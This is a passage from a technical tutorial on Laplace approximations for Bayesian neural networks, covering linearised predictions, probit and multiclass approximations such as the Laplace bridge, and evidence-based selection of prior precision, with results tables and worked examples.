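| Waveform | 0.335 | 0.516 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Digits | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.150 |
| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.482 | 0.241 | 0.327 | 0.227 |

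Linearisation beat sampling on all eight data sets, but it had a lower NLL than the trained network on only three. It did much worse than the trained network on digits, where its ECE was 0.141 compared with 0.016. Refinement reduced the linearised network's ECE to 0.054. The diagonal posterior was never better than the full one, and it was far worse on vehicle and digits.

### Image networks and the role of damping

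For larger networks, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer used KFAC without damping and compared it with the damped KFAC posterior of Ritter and colleagues. They also tried the Gaussian process form, building the kernel from only 3,200 training images. The results below are for the CIFAR-10 network from the beginning of this section, a convolutional network with nine blocks. AUROC measures how well the entropy of the predictions separates CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers.

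| Prediction | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 80.9 | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Sampled, diagonal | 21.7 | 2.110 | 0.097 | 0.700 |
| Sampled, KFAC | 21.7 | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampled, damped KFAC | 80.8 | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised, diagonal | 80.3 | 0.968 | 0.348 | 0.743 |
| Linearised, KFAC | 81.4 | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| Gaussian process | 81.0 | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

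Damping restored almost all of the accuracy that sampling had lost, which explains why Ritter and colleagues had not reported the collapse. It adds precision in the directions that cause the collapse, which are those that the data constrain weakly or not at all. In the two-weight network, if we add 10 to both eigenvalues of the GGN as a crude form of damping, the sampled networks' mean slope recovers from 0.55 to 0.98. But the standard deviation falls to 0.32, well below the true posterior's 0.47.

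Damping was not enough on fully connected networks. The next table gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE, for the other five networks. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes.

| Network | Trained | Sampled, KFAC | Sampled, damped | Linearised, KFAC | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2 / 0.006 | 92.9 / 0.315 | 93.1 / 0.111 | 98.4 / 0.007 | 98.2 / 0.003 |
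| MNIST, convolutional | 99.4 / 0.002 | 97.8 / 0.660 | 99.1 / 0.031 | 99.4 / 0.003 | 99.4 / 0.002 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.1 / 0.026 | 82.0 / 0.319 | 83.3 / 0.094 | 88.6 / 0.021 | 88.0 / 0.010 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.4 / 0.017 | 84.4 / 0.411 | 91.2 / 0.024 | 92.3 / 0.012 | 91.4 / 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 77.4 / 0.045 | 72.5 / 0.390 | 77.4 / 0.012 | 77.4 / 0.043 | 77.4 / 0.013 |

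Underfitting can leave accuracy nearly intact and still make the predicted probabilities badly calibrated. On MNIST, the sampled convolutional networks classified 97.8% of the digits correctly, but their ECE of 0.660 implies an average confidence of only about 32%. With the larger CIFAR-10 network, the sampled networks were usually wrong, but their ECE was only 0.095 because their confidence was also low.

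Linearisation makes damping unnecessary. When Immer, Korzepa and Bauer combined the linearised network with the damped posterior, accuracy was nearly the same as without damping. The fully connected MNIST network reached 98.4% in both cases, and the larger CIFAR-10 network reached 81.2% with damping and 81.4% without.

The gains over the trained network are smaller and less consistent than those over sampling. The gain of half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between training runs. It may not come from linearisation, because each method had its own weight decay, chosen on validation data, so the methods did not always start from the same trained network. Detection of unfamiliar images improved more clearly on some networks. For the fully connected MNIST network, AUROC against pictures of clothes rose from 0.806 to 0.970. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, AUROC stayed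 at 0.809, and damped sampling gave the best ECE.

On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the linearised KFAC version had a worse ECE than the trained network (0.084 against 0.066), while the Gaussian process reached 0.017. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer attribute the difference to the covariance, because the Gaussian process implicitly uses the full GGN, including correlations between layers. This is plausible, given how badly the diagonal version did, but the methods also differ in other ways. The Gaussian process was fitted to only a small part of the training data, which would leave its variances too large, so Immer and colleagues rescaled the prior by a factor chosen on validation data. Tuning this factor directly changes the width of the error bars, which may account for some of the better calibration.

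## Turning output variance into class probabilities

For regression, only one step separates the Gaussian over the network's output from a prediction. As in MacKay's framework, one adds the noise variance:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\big(y;\,f(x;\theta_*),\;J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top+\sigma^2I\big).$$

In the two-weight network of the previous section, the output at $x=3$ has variance 1.64 and the noise has variance 1, so a new measurement there has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.64+1}=1.62$.

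A classifier's output is a logit, which a sigmoid or softmax must still convert into probabilities. With two classes, let the logit have mean $a$ (the trained network's value) and variance $s^2$. The probability of class 1 is then an average over all plausible logits:

$$p=\int\operatorname{sigmoid}(t)\,\mathcal N(t;\,a,s^2)\,dt .$$

The average probability differs from the sigmoid of the average logit. If the logit has mean $a=3$ and standard deviation $s=3$, a logit one standard deviation above the mean raises the probability from 0.953 to only 0.998, but one standard deviation below lowers it to 0.5. Averaging therefore gives a less confident prediction than the trained network's 0.953.

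### MacKay's approximation

The integral has no closed form, but it would have one if the sigmoid were replaced by $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal. The two curves have similar shapes. At zero, the sigmoid has slope $1/4$ and $\Phi(\lambda t)$ has slope $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the slopes match if $\lambda^2=\pi/8$.

Now $\Phi(\lambda t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is less than $\lambda t$. Averaging it over $t$ gives the probability that $Z-\lambda t$ is negative. This difference is Gaussian, with mean $-\lambda a$ and variance $1+\lambda^2s^2$, so the average is

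$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda a}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2s^2}}\right)\approx\operatorname{sigmoid}(\kappa a),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}},$$

where the last step swaps $\Phi$ back for the sigmoid. This is the probit approximation. Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen used it in 1990, and MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, applied it to neural networks under the name "moderation".

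For a logit with mean 3 and variance 9, $\kappa=0.47$ and the moderated probability is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(1.41)=0.804$. Numerical integration gives 0.806. The second swap, from $\Phi$ back to the sigmoid, is optional because computers can evaluate $\Phi$ directly, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) reports that it improves the result. Leaving it out here gives 0.811.

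The approximation is less accurate for small probabilities. With a logit of 6 and variance 4, it gives the unlikely class a probability of 2.3%, while the integral gives 1.4%. This error hardly matters when choosing between two roughly equal options, but it could matter if the unlikely class is dangerous.

Moderation does not change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5, because $\kappa$ is positive and so $\kappa a$ has the same sign as $a$. The exact integral also preserves these decisions, since the sigmoid is symmetric about zero. Accuracy at this threshold therefore stays the same, but decisions at other thresholds can change. For example, the trained network's 0.953 is above a 90% confidence threshold, but the moderated 0.804 is below it. Unlike temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, moderation can also change the ranking of inputs, because $\kappa$ is smaller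 where the variance is larger.

MacKay tested moderation on 5,000 points, using networks trained on 300 others. The moderated outputs gave better predictions for nearly all the networks, but slightly worse ones for some of the best. This is probably because moderation always moves probabilities towards one half. That helps on average when networks are overconfident, but a network that happened to learn nearly the right function has little overconfidence to correct.

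### More than two classes

With $C$ classes, the linearised network gives a Gaussian over $C$ logits, with mean $\mu$ and $C\times C$ covariance $S$. The average of the softmax over this Gaussian has no closed form either, and approximations differ in how much of $S$ they use.

Monte Carlo sampling averages the softmax over random draws of the logits, using their full covariance. Its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which classifies sleep stages, uses 30 draws per input. In the two-class example with logit 3 and variance 9, 30 draws give a standard error of 0.05, and matching the probit approximation's error would take about 19,000 draws.

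We can also use the draws to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which the average alone does not allow. The entropy of the averaged probabilities measures total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual draws measures the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. In the same example, the total is 0.49 nats, of which 0.26 is aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding).

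Sampling requires a matrix decomposition that takes on the order of $C^3$ operations, and then about $C^2$ operations per draw. This is trivial for ten classes, but for a language model with 100,000 possible next tokens, $S$ alone would have $10^{10}$ entries for every prediction.

The extended probit approximation, from Gibbs's doctoral thesis of 1997, divides each logit by its own factor before applying the softmax:

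$$p_k\approx\operatorname{softmax}_k(\tau),\qquad \tau_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{1+\pi S_{ii}/8}} .$$

The extended formula takes on the order of $C$ operations, but it ignores all covariances and can change which class is predicted. Suppose two independent logits have means 2 and 1.5 and variances 9 and 0. Their difference has mean 0.5 and variance 9, so the binary formula gives class 1 a probability of 0.56, while the extended formula gives it 0.36. Adding 10 to both means should change nothing, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, but the extended formula then gives class 1 a probability of 0.003. Weight decay on the last layer limits this problem in practice because, at an exact minimum, it makes the trained logits sum to zero.

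Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the dependence on a common shift by working with pairs of classes. They rewrite the softmax as

$$\operatorname{softmax}_k(t)=\Big(2-C+\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{1}{\operatorname{sigmoid}(t_k-t_i)}\Big)^{-1}$$

and replace every sigmoid by its average, as if the average of a function were the function of the averages. Applying the binary approximation to each pair then gives

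$$p_k\approx\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq k}\exp\frac{-(\mu_k-\mu_i)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}(S_{kk}+S_{ii}-2S_{ik})}}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The results do not quite sum to 1, so one divides them by their total. The formula reduces to MacKay's for two classes. It uses every covariance and takes on the order of $C^2$ operations. Lu and colleagues also give two simpler versions, one without the covariances and one that keeps only $S_{kk}$, and found that the simplest worked equally well in their tests.

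### The Laplace bridge

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class, the mean probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\sum_j\alpha_j$, and the distribution becomes narrower as the parameters grow. Converting the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet would give us the mean, the variance and the distribution of any group of classes in closed form.

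MacKay worked out the opposite conversion in 1998. As a function of the logits, the Dirichlet density is proportional to $\prod_k\operatorname{softmax}_k(t)^{\alpha_k}$, which has a single rounded peak, and a Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian there. *Kernel Topic Models* (2011) inverted the map and named it the Laplace bridge. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, brought it to neural networks:

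$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{S_{kk}}\Big(1-\frac2C+\frac{e^{\mu_k}}{C^2}\sum_{l}e^{-\mu_l}\Big).$$

The formula takes on the order of $C$ operations and again ignores covariances. Its main advantage is speed. For a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set, Hobbhahn and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds for the network itself, 8.2 seconds for 1,000 draws per image and 0.014 seconds for the bridge. The saving can be smaller, as Mucsányi and colleagues found that 1,000 draws added only about 7% to the running time of a ResNet-50.

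A weakness of the bridge is that its mean does not depend on the overall level of uncertainty. In the formula, multiplying all of $S$ by a constant changes every $\alpha_k$ by the same factor, so only the spread of the Dirichlet changes. In the two-class example, the logits are 1.5 and −1.5, always sum to zero and have variance 2.25 each, so their difference has mean 3 and variance 9. The bridge gives $\alpha=(2.34,\,0.12)$, whose mean for the first class is 0.953, exactly the trained network's confidence before any moderation.

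This may explain a pattern in Hobbhahn and colleagues' results. The table gives the average confidence of networks with a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

| Training data | Test data | Diagonal, 1,000 draws | Diagonal, bridge | KFAC, 1,000 draws | KFAC, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.857 | 0.966 |
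| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.643 | 0.647 | 0.484 | 0.648 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.593 | 0.520 | 0.458 | 0.520 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.590 | 0.757 | 0.593 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.461 | 0.170 | 0.453 | 0.173 |

Switching from a diagonal to a KFAC posterior considerably changed the sampled confidence in the first three rows but hardly changed the bridge's. The CIFAR-100 network classified 76.6% of its test images correctly, so the sampled confidence was close to its accuracy and the bridge was badly underconfident. However, the two methods separated familiar from unfamiliar images about equally well, and Hobbhahn and colleagues preferred the bridge because it was faster.

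They also proved that the Dirichlet variance of a class grows with the variance of its logit if the class has a large enough share of the total $\sum_j\alpha_j$, with a threshold between a third and a half. This condition held in 99.8% of cases for the CIFAR-10 network on its own test set, but in only 16.6% for the CIFAR-100 network on images of house numbers. A failure of the condition does not prove that the approximation is poor.

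The full Dirichlet is useful for ranking answers. On ImageNet, Hobbhahn and colleagues started with the most probable class and added the next most probable as long as its distribution overlapped with that of the class before it. The lists averaged 1.7 classes and contained the right answer 79.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the single most probable class. A classifier that may give more than one answer will inevitably be right more often, so a fairer comparison would be with lists of the same average length chosen another way.

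### Which approximation to use

Recent sources disagree about the bridge. *laplax* (2025), the paper on the software library of the same name, recommends it for calibration when variances are large, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues report that it does much worse than sampling. For the formula above, the recommendation is hard to justify if all the variances grow together, because this growth does not affect the mean. The bridge is still used, for example in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), to speed up robustness guarantees for classifiers.

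How well the extended probit works depends on the problem. David (2025), in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that it performed much like sampling on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.338 when the prior precision was chosen using the evidence. For language models, *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) samples logits with their full covariance, citing earlier comparisons in which this beat both the extended probit and the Laplace bridge. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that both of these closed-form approximations use only the variances of the logits.

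Mucsányi and colleagues propose changing the classifier instead of approximating the softmax. They apply a sigmoid or $\Phi$ to each logit separately and divide the results by their sum. The average of each numerator is exactly $\Phi(\mu_k/\sqrt{1+S_{kk}})$ for $\Phi$, and MacKay's approximation gives it for the sigmoid. They then replace the average of the ratio with the ratio of the averages, which is exact if the denominator does not vary. Their theorem bounds the total error by a constant for the probit step, which does not grow with the number of classes, plus a term that goes to zero as the variance of the denominator does. The approach also yields a Dirichlet distribution.

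On ImageNet, the closed form for the sigmoid had an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 draws from the same model. For $\Phi$ the two were almost equal, at 0.0114 and 0.0118. The closed form's lower ECE with the sigmoid must come from an approximation error that happens to improve calibration, since 1,000 draws already approximate the model's true average closely. The proposal also loses some of the Laplace approximation's convenience, because it involves training with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. In the ImageNet experiments this meant 50 further epochs (passes through the training data), starting from a network pretrained with a softmax.

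| Method | Information used from $S$ | Result | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, $n$ draws | everything | samples of the probabilities | $C^3+nC^2$ |
| Extended probit | variances | mean | $C$ |
| Pairwise mean field | everything | mean | $C^2$ |
| Laplace bridge | variances | Dirichlet | $C$ |
| Normalised sigmoid or $\Phi$ | variances | mean or Dirichlet | $C$ |

### Confidence far from the data

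MacKay's formula also explains why a Gaussian over the weights limits the overconfidence of ReLU networks. Once an input $x$, scaled by a growing factor $\delta$, has reached its final region, a two-class network's logit is

$$f(\delta x;\theta_*)=\delta\,u^\top x+c .$$

This growth normally drives the trained network's confidence to 1. But $u$ depends on the weights. Differentiating the logit with respect to the weights gives $\delta v$ plus a constant vector, where $v$ is the gradient of $u^\top x$. The standard deviation of the linearised logit therefore approaches $\delta\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$, which grows at the same rate. In the moderated logit $\kappa f$, the two factors of $\delta$ cancel:

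$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}|\kappa f(\delta x)|=\frac{|u^\top x|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,v^\top\Sigma v}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s_{\min}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}} .$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of $u$ with respect to the weights, and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the posterior covariance. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the sigmoid of the right-hand side is an upper bound on confidence. If only the last layer's weights $w$ are uncertain, the bound becomes $\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\lVert w_*\rVert/\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}\big)$.

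In the simplest case, the logit is $wx$, where $w$ has posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. As $x$ grows, the predicted class probability approaches 1 if $w$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The exact average over the posterior therefore tends to 0.977, the probability that $w$ is positive. The probit approximation tends to 0.96.

The theorem does not guarantee that confidence far from the training data is close to one half. If the last layer's weights have norm 5 and the narrowest direction of the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is $\operatorname{sigmoid}(80)$, which is effectively 1. The narrowest direction is the one the data constrain most tightly, so more training data tend to loosen the bound. Kristiadi and colleagues also showed that, in networks without biases, confidence rises with distance towards its limit once the scaled input has reached its final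 region. The theorem does not cover unfamiliar inputs at ordinary distances, such as photographs of objects outside the known classes.

The proof covers two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. Kristiadi and colleagues scaled noise images by 2,000 and measured the average confidence of networks with a Laplace approximation on the last layer. Average confidence was 17% for a CIFAR-10 network, close to the 10% that a uniform guess would give, but 99.9% for an MNIST network. A KFAC posterior over all layers reduced the MNIST figure to 56%.

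In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the last-layer approximation lowered confidence from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise scaled by 100, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on the ordinary test images. Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior variance partly to make the network uncertain on noise images, so the scaled-noise test favours the method. They also proved that, with the trained weights held fixed, a larger prior variance lowers the moderated confidence at every input, including familiar ones.

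## Choosing the prior precision in deep networks

The prior precision $\alpha$ has a very uneven effect on the linearised network's error bars. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the data part of the GGN, and $g(x)$ the gradient of a single output with respect to the weights. The variance of that output is

$$\sum_i\frac{\big(g(x)^\top u_i\big)^2}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

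Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures of 1,000 and 0. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 barely changes the variance of an output that depends only on the first direction. If an output also has a sensitivity of 1 to the second direction, its standard deviation rises from 1 to 10. In regression, the gradient at a training input has no component along directions of zero curvature, so $\alpha$ matters most for inputs unlike the training data.

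One way to choose $\alpha$ is to hold back some labelled examples and pick the value with the lowest NLL on them. The held-out NLL directly measures the quality of predictions, but validation examples usually resemble the training data, so it gives little evidence about the error bars on dissimilar inputs. A grid search is also impractical when each layer has its own precision, since ten candidate values for each of twenty layers give $10^{20}$ combinations.

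Maximising the evidence avoids this search, but it doesn't measure the undetermined directions either. MacKay's update rule sets $\alpha=\gamma/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\gamma$ is the number of well-determined parameters, and the prior then applies this value to all the other directions. This is sensible only if weights that share an $\alpha$ have a common scale.

### Updating the constants during training

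The determinant of the Hessian had kept this method out of reach for large networks. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, computed it from the Kronecker factors of KFAC. If layer $l$ has $P_l$ weights, its own precision $\alpha_l$ and factors with eigenvalues $a_i^{(l)}$ and $b_j^{(l)}$, the log evidence is approximately

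$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)+\sum_l\Big[\frac{P_l}{2}\log\alpha_l-\frac{\alpha_l}{2}\lVert\theta_l\rVert^2-\frac12\sum_{i,j}\log\big(Na_i^{(l)}b_j^{(l)}+\alpha_l\big)\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha_l$ to zero gives MacKay's update rule for that layer. Immer and colleagues take gradient steps instead, and they take them while the network is still training:

1. Train the weights as usual for several epochs with the current precisions.
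2. Pass once through the training data to compute the curvature and its eigenvalues.
3. Take many gradient steps on the precisions, typically 100, reusing those eigenvalues.
4. Return to the first step with the new precisions as weight decay.

Computing the curvature takes most of the extra time, so on larger problems it was updated only every five to ten epochs. With KFAC, training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 took about twice as long as a single ordinary run, or about as long as a grid search over two settings. On a residual network, the method reliably optimised about 400 constants.

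Partway through training, the weights are not yet at the minimum that the formula assumes. Keeping the gradient $g$ in the Laplace expansion adds a term $\frac12g^\top H^{-1}g$ to the log evidence, but this did not help in practice. Immer and colleagues suspect this is because the term implicitly moves the weights by a full Newton step, which often diverges. They also had to drop damping. With the damped KFAC matrix of Ritter and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.5% to 76.4%, presumably because damping distorts the prior, which the method is meant to estimate.

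The table gives test accuracy in percent, followed by NLL. For the first five networks, the baseline is a prior precision chosen on validation data. For the ResNet-20 in the last row, it is a set of published training settings.

| Network | Baseline | Evidence, KFAC | Evidence, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2 / 0.061 | 98.4 / 0.053 | 97.1 / 0.095 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.4 / 0.017 | 99.5 / 0.016 | 99.5 / 0.019 |
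| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.1 / 0.347 | 89.8 / 0.305 | 85.7 / 0.400 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.4 / 0.258 | 92.1 / 0.233 | 91.7 / 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4 / 0.680 | 80.5 / 0.644 | 80.2 / 0.600 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 83.7 / 1.060 | 86.1 / 0.595 | 85.8 / 0.464 |

The KFAC version beat the baseline on every network. Part of the gain may come from using one precision for the weights and another for the biases in each layer, which would have been hard to tune with a validation search.

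The diagonal version, which uses the empirical Fisher, worked well on convolutional networks but did worse than choosing the precision by validation on fully connected ones. A diagonal matrix overestimates $\gamma$ when weights are correlated. For two weights with curvature 10 each and a cross term of 9, the eigenvalues are 19 and 1, so with $\alpha=1$ the true $\gamma$ is 1.45, but the diagonal alone gives 1.82. A larger $\gamma$ means a larger $\alpha$ and so more weight decay, which may explain why the fully connected networks underfitted.

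For the ResNet-20, the diagonal version also reduced ECE from 0.127 to 0.048 and raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.814 to 0.901. Most of this advantage disappeared when training included altered copies of the images (data augmentation). The baseline then reached an ECE of 0.069 and an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.054 and 0.900 for the diagonal version and 0.068 and 0.896 for KFAC.

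These experiments test the evidence mainly as a way of setting weight decay. On eight UCI regression data sets, Immer and colleagues compared the plain predictions of evidence-trained networks with Bayesian predictions that Foong and colleagues had tuned on validation data. The plain predictions were as good or better on six. They were much worse on yacht, a very small data set, with an NLL of 5.89 compared with 1.01 for the tuned linearised Laplace approximation. Adding linearised error bars to the evidence-trained networks clearly helped only on yacht, where it lowered the NLL to 3.51. On the UCI digits data, a classification problem, adding linearised uncertainty raised the NLL from 0.13 to 0.31 and the ECE from 0.06 to 0.20. Linearised predictions with a prior chosen on validation data did almost as badly on digits, with an NLL of 0.26, so the choice of prior was not the main cause.

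### Ranking architectures

Immer and colleagues also used the evidence to compare about 40 trained networks on each of three image data sets. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is surprising because they approximated the Hessian with only the diagonal empirical Fisher, and MacKay had found that a crude Hessian is much less reliable for comparing models than for setting decay constants.

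On Fashion-MNIST the correlation was 0.69. The most accurate network, with 1.6 million weights, classified 93.4% of the test images correctly and had a log evidence of −0.436 per training example. A network with only 566 weights had a higher log evidence of −0.417 but an accuracy of only 85.3%. Over 60,000 training images, this difference gives odds of about $e^{1100}$ in favour of the less accurate network. The diagonal approximation may be partly responsible. The product of a positive definite matrix's diagonal entries is never smaller than its determinant, so ignoring correlations between weights lowers the evidence, and a large network has more of these correlations.

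### Evidence at weights that are not a mode

With a network that somebody else has trained, we cannot adjust the weights along with the prior. The usual shortcut is to keep the trained weights $\tilde\theta$ and maximise

$$-\tfrac12\Big[\alpha\lVert\tilde\theta\rVert^2+\log\det\big(I+\tfrac1\alpha G\big)\Big]$$

over $\alpha$, where $G$ is the data part of the GGN for the whole network. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, argued that this usually gives the wrong answer. The formula assumes that $\tilde\theta$ minimises the training loss, but practitioners use noisy gradients and often stop when validation performance is best. Even if $\tilde\theta$ were a minimum for the original weight decay, it would stop being one as soon as $\alpha$ changed.

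The linearised network has the same outputs and Jacobian as the original network at $\tilde\theta$, so the two training losses have the same gradient there. If that gradient isn't zero, $\tilde\theta$ minimises neither loss. But the linearised network's loss is convex, so we can find its minimum $\theta_\star$ without retraining the original network. Antorán and colleagues alternate between minimising this loss over the weights and maximising the evidence over $\alpha$, with $\theta_\star$ in place of $\tilde\theta$ in the norm. They keep the Jacobians and $G$ fixed at their values for the trained weights. The predictive mean is still the trained network's output, so only the error bars change.

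The two-weight network $f(x)=c\,a\,x$, fitted to $(1,\,1.2)$ and $(2,\,2.4)$ with unit noise, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose training stops at $a=3$ and $c=0.4$, which fits both points exactly. The squared norm of these weights is 9.16, and the usual shortcut gives $\alpha=0.11$. The linearised network is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=x\,(0.4a+3c-1.2).$$

The network can fit the data equally well with much smaller weights, about $a=0.10$ and $c=0.79$, whose squared norm is 0.63. Alternating the two optimisations gives $\alpha=1.65$. The posterior standard deviation falls from 3.0 to 0.78 in the direction that the data do not determine.

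Antorán and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small network on a one-dimensional problem. When they computed the evidence with the trained weights, the error bars were wider than the overall spread of the targets. Using $\theta_\star$ instead corrected this. Training for longer did not fix the problem, because the predictions from the two versions of the evidence moved further apart as training continued, both with and without normalisation layers.

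### Normalisation layers and arbitrary scales

Normalisation layers rescale a network's internal signals to a standard spread. Batch normalisation does this over a batch of examples, and layer normalisation over the units of a layer. If we multiply the weights that feed such a layer by $k>0$, the signals and their standard deviation both scale by $k$. The layer divides the signals by their standard deviation, so $k$ cancels and the network's outputs do not change.

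Antorán and colleagues concluded that the training loss has no minimum, because shrinking the normalised weights always reduces the weight-decay penalty without affecting the fit. They also concluded that the error bars depend on the learning rate and batch size, which should not affect the uncertainty of a given function. These settings affect the final value of $k$, which depends on the balance between gradient noise pushing the weights outwards and weight decay pulling them in.

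With a single prior precision, however, they do have an influence. Take one normalised direction with gradient component $j$ and curvature $\lambda$. Making the weights $k$ times larger makes the function $k$ times less sensitive to a fixed change in them, so $j$ becomes $j/k$ and $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda/k^2$. The direction's contribution to the output variance becomes

$$\frac{j^2/k^2}{\lambda/k^2+\alpha}=\frac{j^2}{\lambda+k^2\alpha}.$$

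Setting $k=10$ has the same effect as multiplying the prior precision for these weights by 100. We cannot undo this by dividing $\alpha$ by 100, because the same $\alpha$ also applies to weights that are not normalised. If the normalised weights have their own precision $\alpha''$, maximising the evidence at $\theta_\star$ automatically changes it to $\alpha''/k^2$, and the error bars no longer depend on $k$. This requires a separate precision for each normalised group, usually one per layer.

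Antorán Cabiscol describes an alternative with only one constant, based on Zellner's 1986 g-prior. It gives each weight a prior precision proportional to its diagonal entry in $G$. These entries scale with $1/k^2$, so the cancellation works for any value of the constant.

### What the corrections gained

The table gives the test NLL of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using KFAC to approximate the curvature. Fixup trains residual networks without normalisation layers. All versions of a network have the same mean logits, so the differences within each column come only from the error bars.

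| Weights in the evidence | Batch norm, one precision | Batch norm, per layer | Fixup, one precision | Fixup, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.412 | 0.360 |
| Linearised optimum | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.249 | 0.193 |
| Linearised optimum, simplified model | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.096 |

Moving to the linearised optimum reduced the NLL by two thirds for the batch-norm network. The simplified model in the last row replaces $f_{\text{lin}}$ with $J(x)\theta$. For a network whose weights are all normalised except in the final layer, the two functions are the same, but $J(x)\theta$ is easier to optimise. For the Fixup network the functions differ, but the NLL still fell, so a more accurate optimum cannot fully explain the improvement.

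Separate precisions made no clear difference to the batch-norm network, for which the theory recommends them, but they helped the Fixup network. Results on smaller networks were also mixed. On a U-Net that reconstructs images from noisy tomographic measurements, the linearised optimum improved the NLL from −1.16 to −1.79, and separate precisions improved it further to −2.24. On a small transformer, the linearised optimum and separate precisions each reduced the NLL from 0.310 to 0.162 on their own, and combining them gave no further improvement. Separate precisions made a small Fixup network slightly worse. The case for using them in normalised networks therefore depends more on consistency than on measured performance.

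### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Networks without normalisation layers can have a similar ambiguity. A ReLU unit satisfies $\operatorname{ReLU}(sz)=s\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ for any $s>0$, so we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by $s$ and divide its outgoing weights by $s$ without changing the network's function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) showed that this rescaling changes the evidence, the chosen prior precision and the error bars.

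Their simplest example is $f(x)=c\operatorname{ReLU}(ax)$ with positive weights and inputs. Let $\kappa=\sum_nx_n^2/\sigma^2$, and let $q=(sa)^2+(c/s)^2$ be the squared norm of the rescaled weights. The GGN has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $\kappa q$, so the part of the log evidence that depends on $\alpha$ and $s$ is

$$\frac12\log\frac{\alpha}{\kappa q+\alpha}-\frac{\alpha q}{2}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $\alpha(\kappa q+\alpha)=\kappa$, and so

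$$\alpha_\star=\frac{-\kappa q+\sqrt{\kappa^2q^2+4\kappa}}{2}.$$

For $\kappa=5$ and $a=c=1$, $q=2$ and $\alpha_\star=0.477$. Rescaling by $s=2$ changes the weights to 2 and 0.5 but leaves the function the same. Now $q=4.25$ and $\alpha_\star=0.233$, and the evidence falls by about half. The output's standard deviation at $x=1$ hardly changes, from 0.437 to 0.445, because the output doesn't depend on the undetermined direction. The posterior variance in that direction doubles, from 2.1 to 4.3. In a larger network, the outputs at unfamiliar inputs may well depend on such directions.

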